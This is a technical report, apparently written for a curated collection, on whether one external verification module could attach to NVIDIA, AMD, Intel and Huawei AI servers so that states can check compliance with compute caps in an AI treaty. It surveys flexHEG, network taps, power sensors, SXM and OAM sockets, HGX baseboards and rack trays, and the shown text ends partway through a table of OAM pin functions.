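# Attaching one external verification module to NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei AI servers

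## What an external verification module must do, and the parts of a server it could reach

A verification module is a device that attaches to an AI server, observes it from outside the AI chips, and produces evidence of what the server's owner used it for. Researchers have proposed such devices as a way for states to check each other's compliance with an international agreement on AI, such as a cap on the computation used to train any one model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest thinking of the problem as how the United States and China would each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement.

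The two countries' data centres hold different machines. NVIDIA makes most of the world's accelerators (chips built to run AI calculations), AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon make others, and Huawei is the main Chinese supplier. The chips come on boards that do not fit one another's sockets, in servers with different controllers and connectors. The two governments could agree on a separate verification device for each type of machine, but both sides would then have to take apart samples of every device to confirm that it reports accurately and leaks nothing. A single design that worked everywhere would save a great deal of inspection and probably argument too. Whether such a design is possible depends mostly on the details of the boards and connectors.

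### Why attach a device from outside

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover runs the AI hardware and tries to show that it is complying, but may be dishonest, so the verifier checks its claims. The prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party. In a treaty between rivals, each state would be the prover in its own data centres and the verifier in the other's.

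The prover declares its large workloads. The verifier must then establish that those workloads ran as described and obeyed the rules, that the known data centres ran no other large workloads, and that there are no hidden data centres. A module on a server can supply evidence about the work that server did, declared or not. It cannot help find hidden data centres, so states need other tools for that, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards.

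Many AI chips already have security features that could sign records of their own activity. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. But a verifier in Washington would have to rely on signatures from Huawei chips, and a verifier in Beijing on signatures from NVIDIA chips. Designers of fast chips also tend to sacrifice security for speed, and nobody can repair most flaws in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate device can have its own supply chain, be designed with security as the priority, and be added to chips already in place.

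*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include off-chip verification. The paper regards off-chip verification as a possible way to cover chips with no security features of their own, but leaves open whether it can cover every case.

This reduces the trust problem but does not remove it, because somebody still has to make the module's own chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of methods for checking a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker might add a malicious circuit block from an outside supplier, alter the doping of a few transistors, or swap the die inside the package. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem with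 a gateway at the edge of the data centre that does not need any processor trusted by both sides.

The prover also worries that a module with hidden functions could steal model weights or sabotage a cluster. Baker and colleagues propose a device that is as simple as possible, open source and the same for all parties. Their proposal also includes physical scans, tear-downs of a random sample, and a physical limit on what the device can transmit. They therefore favor a common design for security reasons, separate from its convenience.

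### From the accelerator to the rack

Most AI servers have broadly the same parts, whoever makes them. From the inside out:

| Level | What is there | Signals at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator package | One or more computing dies, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them | Model weights, intermediate results and instructions |
| Module | The package on a small board with its own connector, such as NVIDIA's SXM or the open OAM design | Links to other accelerators, a link to the host, power, slow management lines |
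| Baseboard | A larger board that carries several modules, often eight | Traffic among the accelerators, host links, temperature and power readings |
| Host board | The main processors (CPUs) and their memory | Data and commands on their way to the accelerators |
| Management controller | A small separate computer, the BMC, that monitors and controls the server | Temperatures, voltages, fan speeds, firmware versions, power-on and reset commands |
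| Network cards | The server's connection to other servers and to storage | Everything the server exchanges over those networks |
| Power supply | Converters and cables that feed the boards | Current and voltage |
| Rack | Servers or trays, network switches, power distribution | Total power, and traffic on the cables that leave the rack |

Links further from the chip carry less data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives rough figures for the H100: about 3 terabytes a second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (NVIDIA's link between accelerators), and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the general-purpose bus leading towards the wider network. A device on the PCIe bus would handle less than a twentieth of the data that a device at the memory would. This makes it much easier to build but gives the prover more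 opportunity to hide things. Recording everything is still impractical, because at 100 gigabytes a second, Baker and colleagues' round figure for a server-level tap, a one-terabyte drive fills in ten seconds. The device therefore has to take random samples or process the data as it passes.

Newer machines do not always follow the order in the table. NVIDIA's NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators, with four in each computing tray, and NVLink connects the trays through separate switches elsewhere in the rack. Traffic that would stay on the baseboard of an eight-accelerator server therefore crosses the whole rack. Other networks link the rack to its neighbours, to storage and the internet, and to the management controllers.

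### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a series of reports for the British research funder ARIA, describes one of the most detailed designs for a module of this kind. The design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure.

The guarantee processor is a small, ideally open-source processor that sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. It reads the data and instructions going in and out, checks them against an agreed claim or rule, and signs a certificate with the result. A certificate might confirm that a model's training stayed under a set number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. The check runs on the device, so the prover does not have to hand its model to an inspector.

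The enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory. Without it, the owner could unplug the processor or wire it to something harmless. If sensors detect a breach, the device wipes its secret keys and can no longer sign certificates. One enclosure can hold a single accelerator or several that share a guarantee processor. For verification, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure only needs to make tampering leave traces, so that nobody could interfere with a large number of devices unnoticed. But to enforce a rule about future use, it must disable the accelerator before the owner breaks in.

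Petrie and Aarne leave the position of the guarantee processor open. It could be a sensor that only measures power, a card in a spare PCIe slot, a replacement for the network card or the management card, or a circuit on the accelerator itself. For the strongest guarantees, they favour what they call an interlock, which occupies the only path by which data and instructions can reach the accelerator. An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, which helps with unfamiliar chips, whose makers may not want to explain how they work. However, it has to keep up with the traffic. They estimate that encrypting everything that passes between an H100 and its memory would take work equal to about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3% for NVLink traffic and 0.5% for PCIe traffic.

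The accelerator's manufacturer can integrate these parts into the chip or its board, or a third party can retrofit them later. Integration gives the best access to data, and signals that never leave the chip are hard to forge. It also requires the manufacturer's help, separately for each type of accelerator, and does nothing for accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated flexHEG hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others from frontier AI development, counting from the day the manufacturer starts work. Two periods add up to that range:

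- 1 to 4 years to change all the leading accelerator designs, which they call a rough estimate, since NVIDIA does not publish its design timelines;
- 2.7 to 3.9 years after the launch of a new generation for the old one to stop being useful at the frontier, a figure based on data from the research group Epoch AI about NVIDIA's installed computing power.

Displacement would take longer if the growth of computing power slowed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a similar range for on-chip mechanisms, with 18 months to 4 years of development followed by 4 years of deployment. But that range comes from an earlier report with Aarne as its lead author, so it is hardly independent. Petrie and Aarne's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, but by their numbers, a manufacturer that began at the end of 2026 would reach it between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

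Retrofitting looks faster in theory. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that works from high-resolution power measurements. But in April 2026 Ansari still rated guarantee-processor designs as needing research and development. Retrofitting also has security drawbacks. An attacker can more easily separate an added part from the accelerator, and someone has to guard the accelerators from the time they leave the factory until technicians fit the part.

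Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals. Three of them describe a common module, which should be compatible with standard racks and interconnects, work with different types of accelerator, and be quick to integrate if countries reach a treaty without years of joint preparation. Another goal, access to the accelerator's workload data, conflicts with these because the richest data is deep inside the package, where designs differ by manufacturer. Connectors further out are more standard but expose less data.

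### Network taps and analog sensors

Baker and colleagues approach the same problem from the side of the evidence. They describe two ways for outside devices to collect it.

A network tap records a random sample of the digital data that accelerators, servers or racks exchange. The sample includes kernels, the small programs that accelerators execute. The verifier then uses chips that both sides have secured to check whether the sample fits the workload that the prover declared. Nobody yet has a complete method for confirming from such a sample that a cluster ran the declared code and nothing else. A tap on encrypted traffic is also useful only if the prover makes the keys available for the analysis.

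Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The verifier uses them to estimate the total computing the accelerators did, and compares that with what the declared work should have needed. If the declarations account for only two-thirds of the active chip-hours, the prover would need to explain the rest. Sensors cannot show that a declaration is true, so Baker and colleagues pair them with re-running random pieces of the declared work on trusted chips. The estimate is also rough, since an accelerator may use from under 1% to around 90% of its theoretical capacity, depending on the workload and how well engineers have tuned it. More recently, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter can detect synchronous training hidden in a declared inference workload, usually within a day.

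Baker and colleagues argue that retrofitting could make insecure chips verifiable without replacing them. However, measuring with small error bars might require a device for every accelerator, and NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but less precise. The strongest taps would have to sit on the links between accelerators or between an accelerator and its memory. Retrofitting is mostly impractical there because NVLink is proprietary and the memory shares a package with the chip. Taps at the network card or beyond are much easier to install, but they miss whatever stays inside the server. Baker and colleagues conclude that off-chip methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing.

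"Retrofittable" can mean anything from clipping a sensor to a cable to replacing a network card that a data-centre operator has spent years building software around.

### When a device fits

A device can be compatible with a server in one way but not in others. Mechanical compatibility means the device has the right size, mounting and connector. Electrical compatibility means its pins carry the signals and voltages the server is designed for. Protocol compatibility means the device and the server can interpret each other's messages.

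The NVL72's management card shows that a module can match a server electrically without fitting it physically. The card follows most of the DC-SCM, an open standard for such cards. According to Petrie and Aarne, the electrical interfaces are the same, but NVIDIA made the card 10% smaller. A standard-sized card would therefore not fit. A card in a PCIe slot may fit and power up but still be unable to read the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA supports direct memory access by other companies' devices, which lets them read that memory without going through the main processor. But Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, in the version they examined, blocks such access. An adapter may fix a mechanical mismatch, but a protocol mismatch can require new firmware, and accelerators with secure boot accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

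Whether a given attachment point could take a common module comes down to four questions.

1. Does the same device fit all the platforms? It has to pass on all three kinds of compatibility, on NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei servers alike. A shared connector is a good start, but it settles little if each vendor assigns the pins differently.

2. What can it observe there? The answers run from the full contents of memory to one power reading for a whole rack. More signals are not always better. As *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out, built-in telemetry gives several readings that update tens of times a second, while an external probe can follow a single signal, such as current, at megahertz rates.

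3. Can the prover feed it false data? For Petrie and Aarne this depends on whether the measurement takes place inside the secure enclosure, and on how far it relies on parts that are open to attack or hard to audit. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) gives a good example. A classifier working from an NVIDIA GPU's own counters recognised training with 98.2% accuracy, but an operator with privileged access to the software could simply return forged values. The adversary here is a state, which might put hundreds of specialists on the task and may have helped to design the module in the first place.

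4. Can technicians fit it without a redesign of the server? Plugging in a card or clamping a probe to a cable is work for the data centre's own staff. A new baseboard needs the manufacturer, and probably years. Cost belongs here too. Petrie and Aarne guess that an increase of 1 to 2% would count as a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, rising to about 5% where regulations required the hardware and 20% where it had high-level backing.

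## NVIDIA's SXM modules, HGX baseboards and rack trays

Apart from ordinary PCIe cards, NVIDIA sells its data-centre GPUs in two arrangements. One is a large board with eight removable GPU modules, which companies such as Dell, Lenovo and GIGABYTE build into servers they design. The other is the 72-GPU rack, where each GPU shares a circuit board with a CPU. A verification module designed for one arrangement may have no place to attach in the other.

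### The module and its socket

An SXM module is a small circuit board with one GPU package on top and dense connectors underneath that plug into a baseboard. Screws tightened to a set torque hold the module down, and a heat sink or liquid-cooled plate covers the GPU. Power, the PCIe link to the host and the NVLink lanes to other GPUs all go through the connectors, so the module needs no cables. The socket is attractive to a verifier because a device between the module and the baseboard would sit on every data path into the GPU.

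NVIDIA has changed the socket several times as power and bandwidth have grown:

| Socket | GPUs | Power per GPU | NVLink bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SXM2 | P100, V100 | 300 W | 160 GB/s (P100), 300 GB/s (V100) |
| SXM3 | V100, 32 GB version | 350 W | 300 GB/s |
| SXM4 | A100 | 400 W | 600 GB/s |
| SXM5 | H100, H200 | 700 W (H100) | 900 GB/s |
| SXM6 | B200 | 1,000 W | 1,800 GB/s |
| "SXM", without a number | B300, Rubin | up to 2,300 W (Rubin) | 1,800 GB/s (B300), 3,600 GB/s (Rubin) |

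Each new SXM number has meant a new socket, so modules with different numbers are not interchangeable. The P100 and V100 both used SXM2, so owners could upgrade in place. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* lists the B200 as SXM6, but NVIDIA calls the B300 and Rubin modules only "SXM", so it is unclear whether they share the B200's socket. A device that fits under the GPU would therefore need at least five versions for NVIDIA alone.

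In 2016 a server maker could have added a verification circuit to its own baseboard, but today it would have to ask NVIDIA. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX versus NVIDIA HGX What is the Difference* describes how, in the P100 generation, each manufacturer built its own baseboard, bought loose modules from NVIDIA and screwed them in. The work was delicate, and one large manufacturer allegedly cracked many trays of GPUs because the thermal paste on its heat sinks was too thick. From SXM3 onwards NVIDIA built the baseboard itself and installed the GPUs and coolers, and by the H100 nobody could buy the modules separately for their own boards.

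### A secret pinout

NVIDIA still kept the SXM2 socket's pinout and mechanical drawings under non-disclosure agreements when the socket was about nine years old. In *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket*, Benchoff (2025) tried to find out which signal was on which pin by using a multimeter to trace the connections on a carrier board. The board, sold on Chinese websites, lets a single SXM2 module run in an ordinary PCIe slot.

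SXM2 has two connectors, one for power and PCIe and the other for NVLink. The first has 400 contacts. Benchoff identified the sixteen PCIe lanes, the clock and reset signals, and 130 contacts that supply 12 volts, but could not map 31 others. The carrier board has no NVLink connector, so the NVLink contacts remained unidentified. One component looked like a temperature sensor, but its output did not change when Benchoff applied ice cubes and 100°C air. It turned out to be a diode whose purpose is still uncertain. Benchoff measured the positions of the connectors and the eight screw mounts with digital calipers, and the module fitted the resulting board.

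So one person with simple tools can work out enough of an old socket's pinout to run the GPU, and the Chinese makers of the carrier board had evidently done so already. A government could work out much more, or could get the pinout from NVIDIA as part of an agreement. But a verifier also has to know that none of the remaining contacts gives the prover another way to move data, so 31 unexplained pins are a problem even if most of them turn out to be unused.

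### What the HGX specification discloses

NVIDIA has been more open about the board that the modules plug into, called the HGX baseboard. In May 2022 it contributed a specification for the H100 version to the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes hardware designs for data centres. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes a board of 553 by 416 mm that stands 153 mm high with its heat sinks and weighs about 32 kg. Seventeen screws fix it to the server. The specification also gives part numbers for the connectors and the force needed to mate them, and refers to a 3D model for the remaining dimensions.

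All the connectors are on one side of the board, and they carry the following:

| Connection | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 8 | One host link for each GPU |
| PCIe 4.0, 2 lanes | 1 | Access to the NVLink switches |
| PCIe 2.0, 1 lane | 1 | Management, through a reprogrammable chip (FPGA) |
| USB 2.0 | 1 | Management, through NVIDIA's own controller on the board |
| I2C, a slow two-wire bus | 2 | Management |
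| General-purpose pins | not stated | Management |
| 54-volt power | several connectors | Up to 6,860 W in total |

The document covers management in two sentences, which list the types of signal and refer to a separate pin map for their locations. Norton and Ober give pin positions for the PCIe clocks, resets and configuration signals, but refer to an NVIDIA design guide for the layout of the PCIe links. They mention no debug port.

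Norton and Ober's specification omits almost all details of the socket between GPU and baseboard. It lists the 32 screws that hold the eight GPUs and the torque for tightening them, which technicians need to know when they return a faulty GPU. It has no pinout for the socket and no dimensions for its connectors. It also does not describe the NVLink signals, beyond stating that the board has four NVLink switch chips.

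These gaps are consistent with NVIDIA's stated aim for the specification, which was to let other accelerator makers use the servers and enclosures that companies had already built for HGX. Those makers need to know how the board connects to the server, but they don't need the details of NVIDIA's socket. Norton and Ober expected UBB 2.0, the next version of OCP's own baseboard, to be a superset of the HGX specification. That makes the edge of the board a much better candidate than the socket for a common attachment point.

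### Could a board go under the GPU?

An interposer is a board that fits between two mating connectors. An interposer under an SXM module would need a copy of the module's connectors on its lower face and a copy of the socket on its upper face. It could pass most signals through and copy some to a monitoring chip. A more ambitious version, an interlock, would route every signal through the monitoring chip.

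Technicians can lift the modules out, but fitting something underneath them is harder. Lenovo's *Remove a GPU*, a service procedure for a B300 server, lists two torque screwdrivers, two long screwdriver bits and a special jig. It also numbers the positions on the board from SXM 1 to SXM 8, but these numbers are unrelated to the socket generations.

One difficulty is height, because the interposer would raise the GPU by its own thickness plus that of a second set of connectors. The module would also need longer screws. In Lenovo's B300 server the GPU and heat sink are a single part, so the heat sink would rise too. An air-cooled server may have a little room above it. A liquid-cooled one probably has less, since the pipes connecting the cold plates leave little freedom to raise a GPU. Height is a bigger problem with the HGX Rubin NVL8, the newest eight-GPU board. GIGABYTE's *G2L4-SD4-LA08*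 fits the board, two CPUs and all the liquid cooling into a server two rack units (about 89 mm) high, while GIGABYTE's air-cooled B200 and B300 servers are eight units high.

The interposer would also produce heat, in a gap that no cold plate touches and little air reaches. A board with only wires and a few sensors would stay cool enough, but a chip that processed all the traffic might not. If the chip's energy use matched Petrie and Aarne's 3% estimate for encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic, it would give off about 20 watts under each module.

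Signal loss looks like the hardest problem. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains why fast signals fade on circuit boards. At high frequencies the current crowds into the surface of the copper, where any roughness adds resistance. The insulating material absorbs part of the energy, and abrupt changes in the path, such as the plated holes that join the layers of a board, reflect some of the signal. An interposer adds copper, insulation, plated holes and another connector to every lane.

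How much this matters depends on the signal's speed. A PCIe 6.0 lane carries 64 gigabits a second, and Chu and colleagues describe a design that sends this signal across about 500 mm of high-grade circuit board. At 200 gigabits a second, a circuit board would have lost too much of the network signal even between the back and front of a GB200 tray, so NVIDIA used cables. NVLink runs at about that speed in Blackwell and twice that in Rubin. NVLink might tolerate a short passive interposer, but NVIDIA had no reason to leave a margin for one. Splitting off part of the signal for a monitoring chip would weaken it further.

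A powered repeater could restore the signal, but it would have to work with NVLink, which is proprietary. NVIDIA now shares the technology with selected partners through its NVLink Fusion programme. In October 2025, it named Intel and Samsung's chip-making division as new members. The maker of a verification module could perhaps join too, if NVIDIA agreed.

Lenovo's *GPU and heat sink module replacement (trained technician only)* restricts the work to technicians Lenovo has certified. For one of its A100 servers, Dell tells technicians who replace the baseboard not to remove any GPUs. The B200 comes under the warranty of the server it is in. None of these documents mentions interposers, but manufacturers seem unlikely to cover a GPU after somebody has put an unapproved board beneath it. Governments could take over that risk, but they would still need people to do the work. A cluster of 100,000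 GPUs has 12,500 eight-GPU servers, each with 32 GPU screws to undo and tighten again. For a water-cooled B200 server, Lenovo's *Remove a front B200 GPU* calls for two people and a lifting device that can hold 181 kg.

An interposer at the socket could observe everything the GPU exchanges with the outside, but not the traffic between the chip and the memory in its own package. If the enclosure covered both the module and the interposer, the prover would find it hard to route data around it. But the design would fit only one generation of one company's modules, and a third party would have great difficulty adding it to existing servers. NVIDIA itself could build the same functions into a future module or baseboard, but that would be an integrated design, with the delay of years that Petrie and Aarne estimated.

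### The edge of the baseboard

The connections that Norton and Ober list are the only wired routes in and out of an H100 board, so a verifier could in principle cover all of them. The baseboard plugs into a part, usually a vertical board called a midplane, that also belongs to the server maker, who could add a monitoring circuit there without changing NVIDIA's hardware. PCIe is a published standard, and companies already sell chips that repeat and switch its signals. The HGX baseboard itself contains several of these repeaters.

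A device at the edge would miss the traffic between the eight GPUs, which travels over NVLink and never reaches the edge. The NVLink connections on an H200 board total 7.2 terabytes a second, according to GIGABYTE, compared with about 1 terabyte a second for eight PCIe links at 128 gigabytes a second each. A training run that fits on eight GPUs would show up as some data going in and a finished model coming out.

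The edge is more useful for monitoring larger runs, which need many servers. In H100 and B200 servers, the network cards are on the host side, so anything a GPU sends to another server must cross the edge first. However, ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA HGX B300 NVL16 is Massively Different* reports that in the B300, NVIDIA has moved eight network chips onto the baseboard and given them their own connectors. Traffic between servers can therefore bypass the host connectors, and a monitor designed for the H100's edge would miss most of the communication in a large training run without a second tap on the network connectors.

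The prover has two obvious ways to mislead a device at the edge. It can encrypt the data, so that the device can measure only the volume and timing of the traffic, or it can solder a hidden connection to the baseboard that bypasses the device. Preventing the bypass requires sealing the whole baseboard in a tamper-evident enclosure that still lets out about 7 kilowatts of heat. This is awkward, but one enclosure would cover eight GPUs.

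Fitting the device would be easier than at the socket, but not simple. The data connectors have to mate directly with the midplane, so an adapter would push the baseboard out of position by its own thickness. For power, NVIDIA allows cables as an alternative. A new midplane would be a cleaner solution, but each server maker would have to design one for each of its models. The makers could share one monitoring chip and circuit design. This seems realistic for new servers, but existing ones would have to be taken out of the rack and partly rebuilt.

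### From modules to rack trays

NVIDIA's rack systems have no separate GPU module. In the GB200 NVL72, two Blackwell GPUs and one Grace CPU share a board that NVIDIA calls Bianca, and two of these boards sit side by side in a tray one rack unit high. A fast on-board link called NVLink-C2C joins each GPU to the CPU. The GB300 has the same basic layout with newer GPUs and network chips.

Eighteen of these compute trays share the rack with nine trays of NVLink switches. At the back, four cartridges hold more than 5,000 copper cables that connect the GPUs to the switches. NVIDIA (2024) added over 100 pounds of steel to the rack so it could withstand 6,000 pounds of force from the mating connectors. In *Case Study*, a talk on the GB200 and GB300, Norton (2025) explained that the rack is tightly spaced partly because this saves about 120 mm over the height of the 27 trays, which improves the NVLink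 signals. If saving 120 mm is worth designing for, the signals probably have little margin for a tap.

NVIDIA also contributed parts of this design to OCP in 2024, including the shape of the trays, the reinforced rack, the power bar, the cooling connections, and the volume and mounting points of the NVLink cartridges. As with HGX, the contribution describes how the parts fit together but not how the GPUs communicate.

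The Vera Rubin NVL72 changes the inside of the tray. Damaged cables had been a major source of faults when workers assembled GB200 trays, so NVIDIA removed them. Boards now plug into a midplane that stands across the middle of the tray. According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA's chief executive said this cut assembly from two hours to five minutes. Each tray has these parts:

- two Strata boards at the back, each with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU
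- the midplane, which carries PCIe signals between the back and front of the tray
- four Orchid boards at the front, each with two network chips and room for a solid-state drive
- a slot for NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor
- a power board for the parts at the front
- a group of small management and security boards, among them NVIDIA's version of the DC-SCM

Liquid cools everything, and one cold plate covers an entire Strata board. Each GPU on the board draws up to 2,300 watts, and liquid metal sits between it and the cold plate. This makes inserting another board under one of these GPUs impractical in a data centre.

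### Which products still have removable GPUs

NVIDIA still offers removable GPU modules. Its current HGX page lists Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin boards, each with eight SXM modules. Its descriptions of the rack systems do not mention SXM modules.

| Product | How the GPUs are mounted | Separate GPU module |
|---|---|---|
| HGX B200 and HGX B300 | Eight SXM modules on a baseboard | Yes |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | Eight SXM modules, with Vera or x86 CPUs on a separate board | Yes, in NVIDIA's preliminary specifications |
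| GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 | Two GPUs and one CPU on each board | No |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Two GPUs and one CPU on each board | No, although the whole board plugs into the tray |

Lenovo's service instructions confirm that technicians can replace single GPUs in B200 and B300 servers. There is less evidence for Rubin. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8* lists 576 "Rubin SXM" GPUs in a group of racks, which agrees with NVIDIA's wording, but GIGABYTE still marks its Rubin server as "to be released". NVIDIA also offers the smaller Vera Rubin NVL4, which has four GPUs and two CPUs, but does not describe how the GPUs attach.

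Chu and colleagues write that most Blackwell GPUs have gone into the 72-GPU racks. A module for the SXM socket or the HGX edge would therefore miss most of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and presumably those in the largest clusters.

### Attachment points in a tray

NVIDIA lets customers replace only three things in the Vera Rubin tray: the BlueField-4 card, the power board and the management boards. The replacements can come from other companies, but they must have the shape NVIDIA prescribes so that they fit the connector on the midplane. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to leave out the BlueField-4 and install their own network card or a cheaper NVIDIA one.

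A verification module could use the BlueField-4's slot if it also did the network card's job. The data that the tray exchanges with storage and users would then pass through the module, but the data that GPUs send to other racks would not, because it goes through the network chips on the Orchid boards. The BlueField-4 can control and monitor those chips. A replacement might be able to do the same with NVIDIA's help, but the chips' reports would be only as reliable as NVIDIA's hardware and firmware.

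The power board has become a less useful place for a meter. In the GB200 tray, all power passes through it, so a meter there would measure the GPUs' power too. In the Vera Rubin tray, 50-volt power goes straight to the Strata boards by a separate path, so a meter on the power board would measure the network and management hardware but not the GPUs.

The midplane is the best place inside the tray to monitor traffic. A Rubin GPU has no direct connection to the network chips, so its data goes to the Vera CPU, across the midplane and then to an Orchid board. A monitor on the midplane could therefore observe everything that leaves the Strata boards except NVLink traffic. This would not work on the GB300, where the GPUs connect directly to network chips at the back of the tray. But customers are not allowed to replace the midplane, and it has little signal margin. NVIDIA initially chose an expensive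 quartz-based material for the midplane and the Orchid boards to reduce signal loss over the long path, and in February 2026 was considering a cheaper one. Adding chips to that path would require a redesign by NVIDIA.

NVLink leaves the tray through connectors at the back, where a module would have to monitor 14.4 terabytes a second per tray, or 3.6 from each of four Rubin GPUs. Pushing the tray into the rack connects NVLink, power and coolant at the same time, so an adapter would have to extend all three. It would also face the same signal losses as an interposer under the GPU.

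Of these attachment points, the slots at the front would make it easiest for the prover to deceive the verifier. The prover could run work that stays within the rack's 72 GPUs, and a device in the BlueField-4's slot would detect little of it. However, the front slots are also the only places where data-centre staff could fit a module in minutes.

A device that fits one of these slots would not fit an HGX server, let alone an AMD or Huawei server. NVIDIA said in October 2025 that it planned to contribute the Vera Rubin tray and rack to OCP as an open standard, which could eventually lead other manufacturers to adopt the slots, but NVIDIA may have switched to a different design by then. Its next rack, Kyber, is due in 2027 with 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs. Kyber mounts the trays vertically, connects them to the NVLink switches through another midplane, and runs on 800 volts instead of 54.

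## The OCP Accelerator Module and its baseboard

The OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) is an open specification for a removable accelerator, and both AMD and Intel sell accelerators that follow it. Its dimensions and pin assignments are public, whereas NVIDIA does not publish those of its SXM sockets. This makes OAM the most promising place to fit one device under accelerators from more than one company. OCP has also tried to make the baseboard for these modules match NVIDIA's HGX baseboard, so a device at the edge of the board might work in all three companies' servers.

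### Why OCP members wrote it

Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* explained in 2019 that accelerators came in many shapes, with different cooling needs, wiring and sometimes unique sockets, so server makers designed whole systems around one or two of them. PCIe cards were an existing standard, but fast links between cards needed extra cables or connectors. These weakened the signals, obstructed airflow and limited how designers could connect the accelerators to one another.

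Engineers from Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu wrote the first version of the OCP Accelerator Module specification, with technical help from Intel and AMD. *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.0* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues) divides a system into a module, a baseboard, a tray and a chassis. Accelerator makers can design the module, and server makers the other three parts, without knowing whose products theirs will be used with. OCP later also specified the baseboard, called the Universal Baseboard (UBB), which holds up to eight modules, supplies their power, and links them to each other, to the host and to the network.

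That was the plan, but AMD and Intel now sell complete baseboards with eight modules on them. Intel presents its Gaudi 3 baseboard as a subsystem that customers can easily move into their own servers. A server maker that wanted a verification circuit on the baseboard would therefore probably have to ask AMD or Intel for it, much as it would have to ask NVIDIA to change an HGX board. Unlike with HGX, another company could legally build its own OAM baseboard from the published documents, although it would still need the accelerator maker's help to get the modules working on it.

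### Three versions of the module

An OAM is a circuit board with the accelerator on top and two 688-pin connectors underneath, which carry all power and data. Four long screws go through the module and the baseboard into a metal plate below.

| | 1.0 (July 2019) | 1.5 (February 2022) | 2.0 (draft of March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 102 × 165 mm | 102 × 165 mm | 102 × 170 mm |
| Distance between the connectors | 102 mm | 102 mm | 107 mm |
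| Height of the mated connectors | 5 mm | 5 mm | 5 or 8 mm |
| Maximum power | 350 W at 12 V, 700 W at 48 V | 350 W at 12 V, 700 W at 48 V | 1,000 W at 48 V |
| 48-volt pins | 16 | 16 | 100 |
| Host links | 1 or 2 of 16 lanes, PCIe 3.0 to 5.0 | 1 or 2 of 16 lanes, PCIe 3.0 to 5.0 | 1 or 2 of 16 lanes, PCIe 5.0 or 6.0 |
| Links to other modules | Up to 7, of 16 to 20 lanes | Up to 7, of 16 to 20 lanes | Up to 7, of up to 16 lanes |

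The figures for the two later versions come from the Open Compute Project (OCP)'s *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5* and *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*. "48 V" is a nominal value, since a full-power module accepts 44 to 59.5 volts. OCP released the final text of version 2.0 in September 2023, according to its list of versions. The list also includes a version 1.1 from July 2020, which added management and security requirements.

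Version 1.5 used a newer model of the connector but kept the module's shape. Version 2.0 moved the connectors 5 mm further apart, so a version 2.0 module cannot plug into an older baseboard. An interposer would need at least two designs to cover OAM, fewer than for NVIDIA's sockets.

### What the pins do

The March 2023 draft accounts for all 1,376 pins of the module. A high-speed lane takes four of them, a pair for each direction.

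| Function | Pins | Fixed, optional or up to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 634 | Fixed |
| 48-volt power | 100 | Fixed |
| 12-volt power | 8 | Optional |
| Host link, 16 lanes | 64 | Position fixed; normally PCIe, but the vendor may use another protocol |
| Links 1 to 7, 112 lanes | 448 | Positions fixed; protocol up to the vendor, who may also give link 7 another use |
| SMBus, a slow management bus, with an alert pin | 3 | Bus required |
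| Second slow bus, controlled by the module (I2C) | 2 | Optional, except for some uses |
| Serial port (UART) | 2 | Optional |
| Main debugging port (JTAG) | 5 | Required |
| Second debugging port | 5 | Optional |
| Management links between modules | 8 | Optional, and specific to the vendor |
| Test pins | 15 | Optional, with no stated function |
| Clocks, resets, small supplies, identification, power control | 45 | Mostly fixed |
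| Reserved for future use | 11 | No function yet |
| Empty positions around the 48-volt pins | 26 | Nobody may use them |

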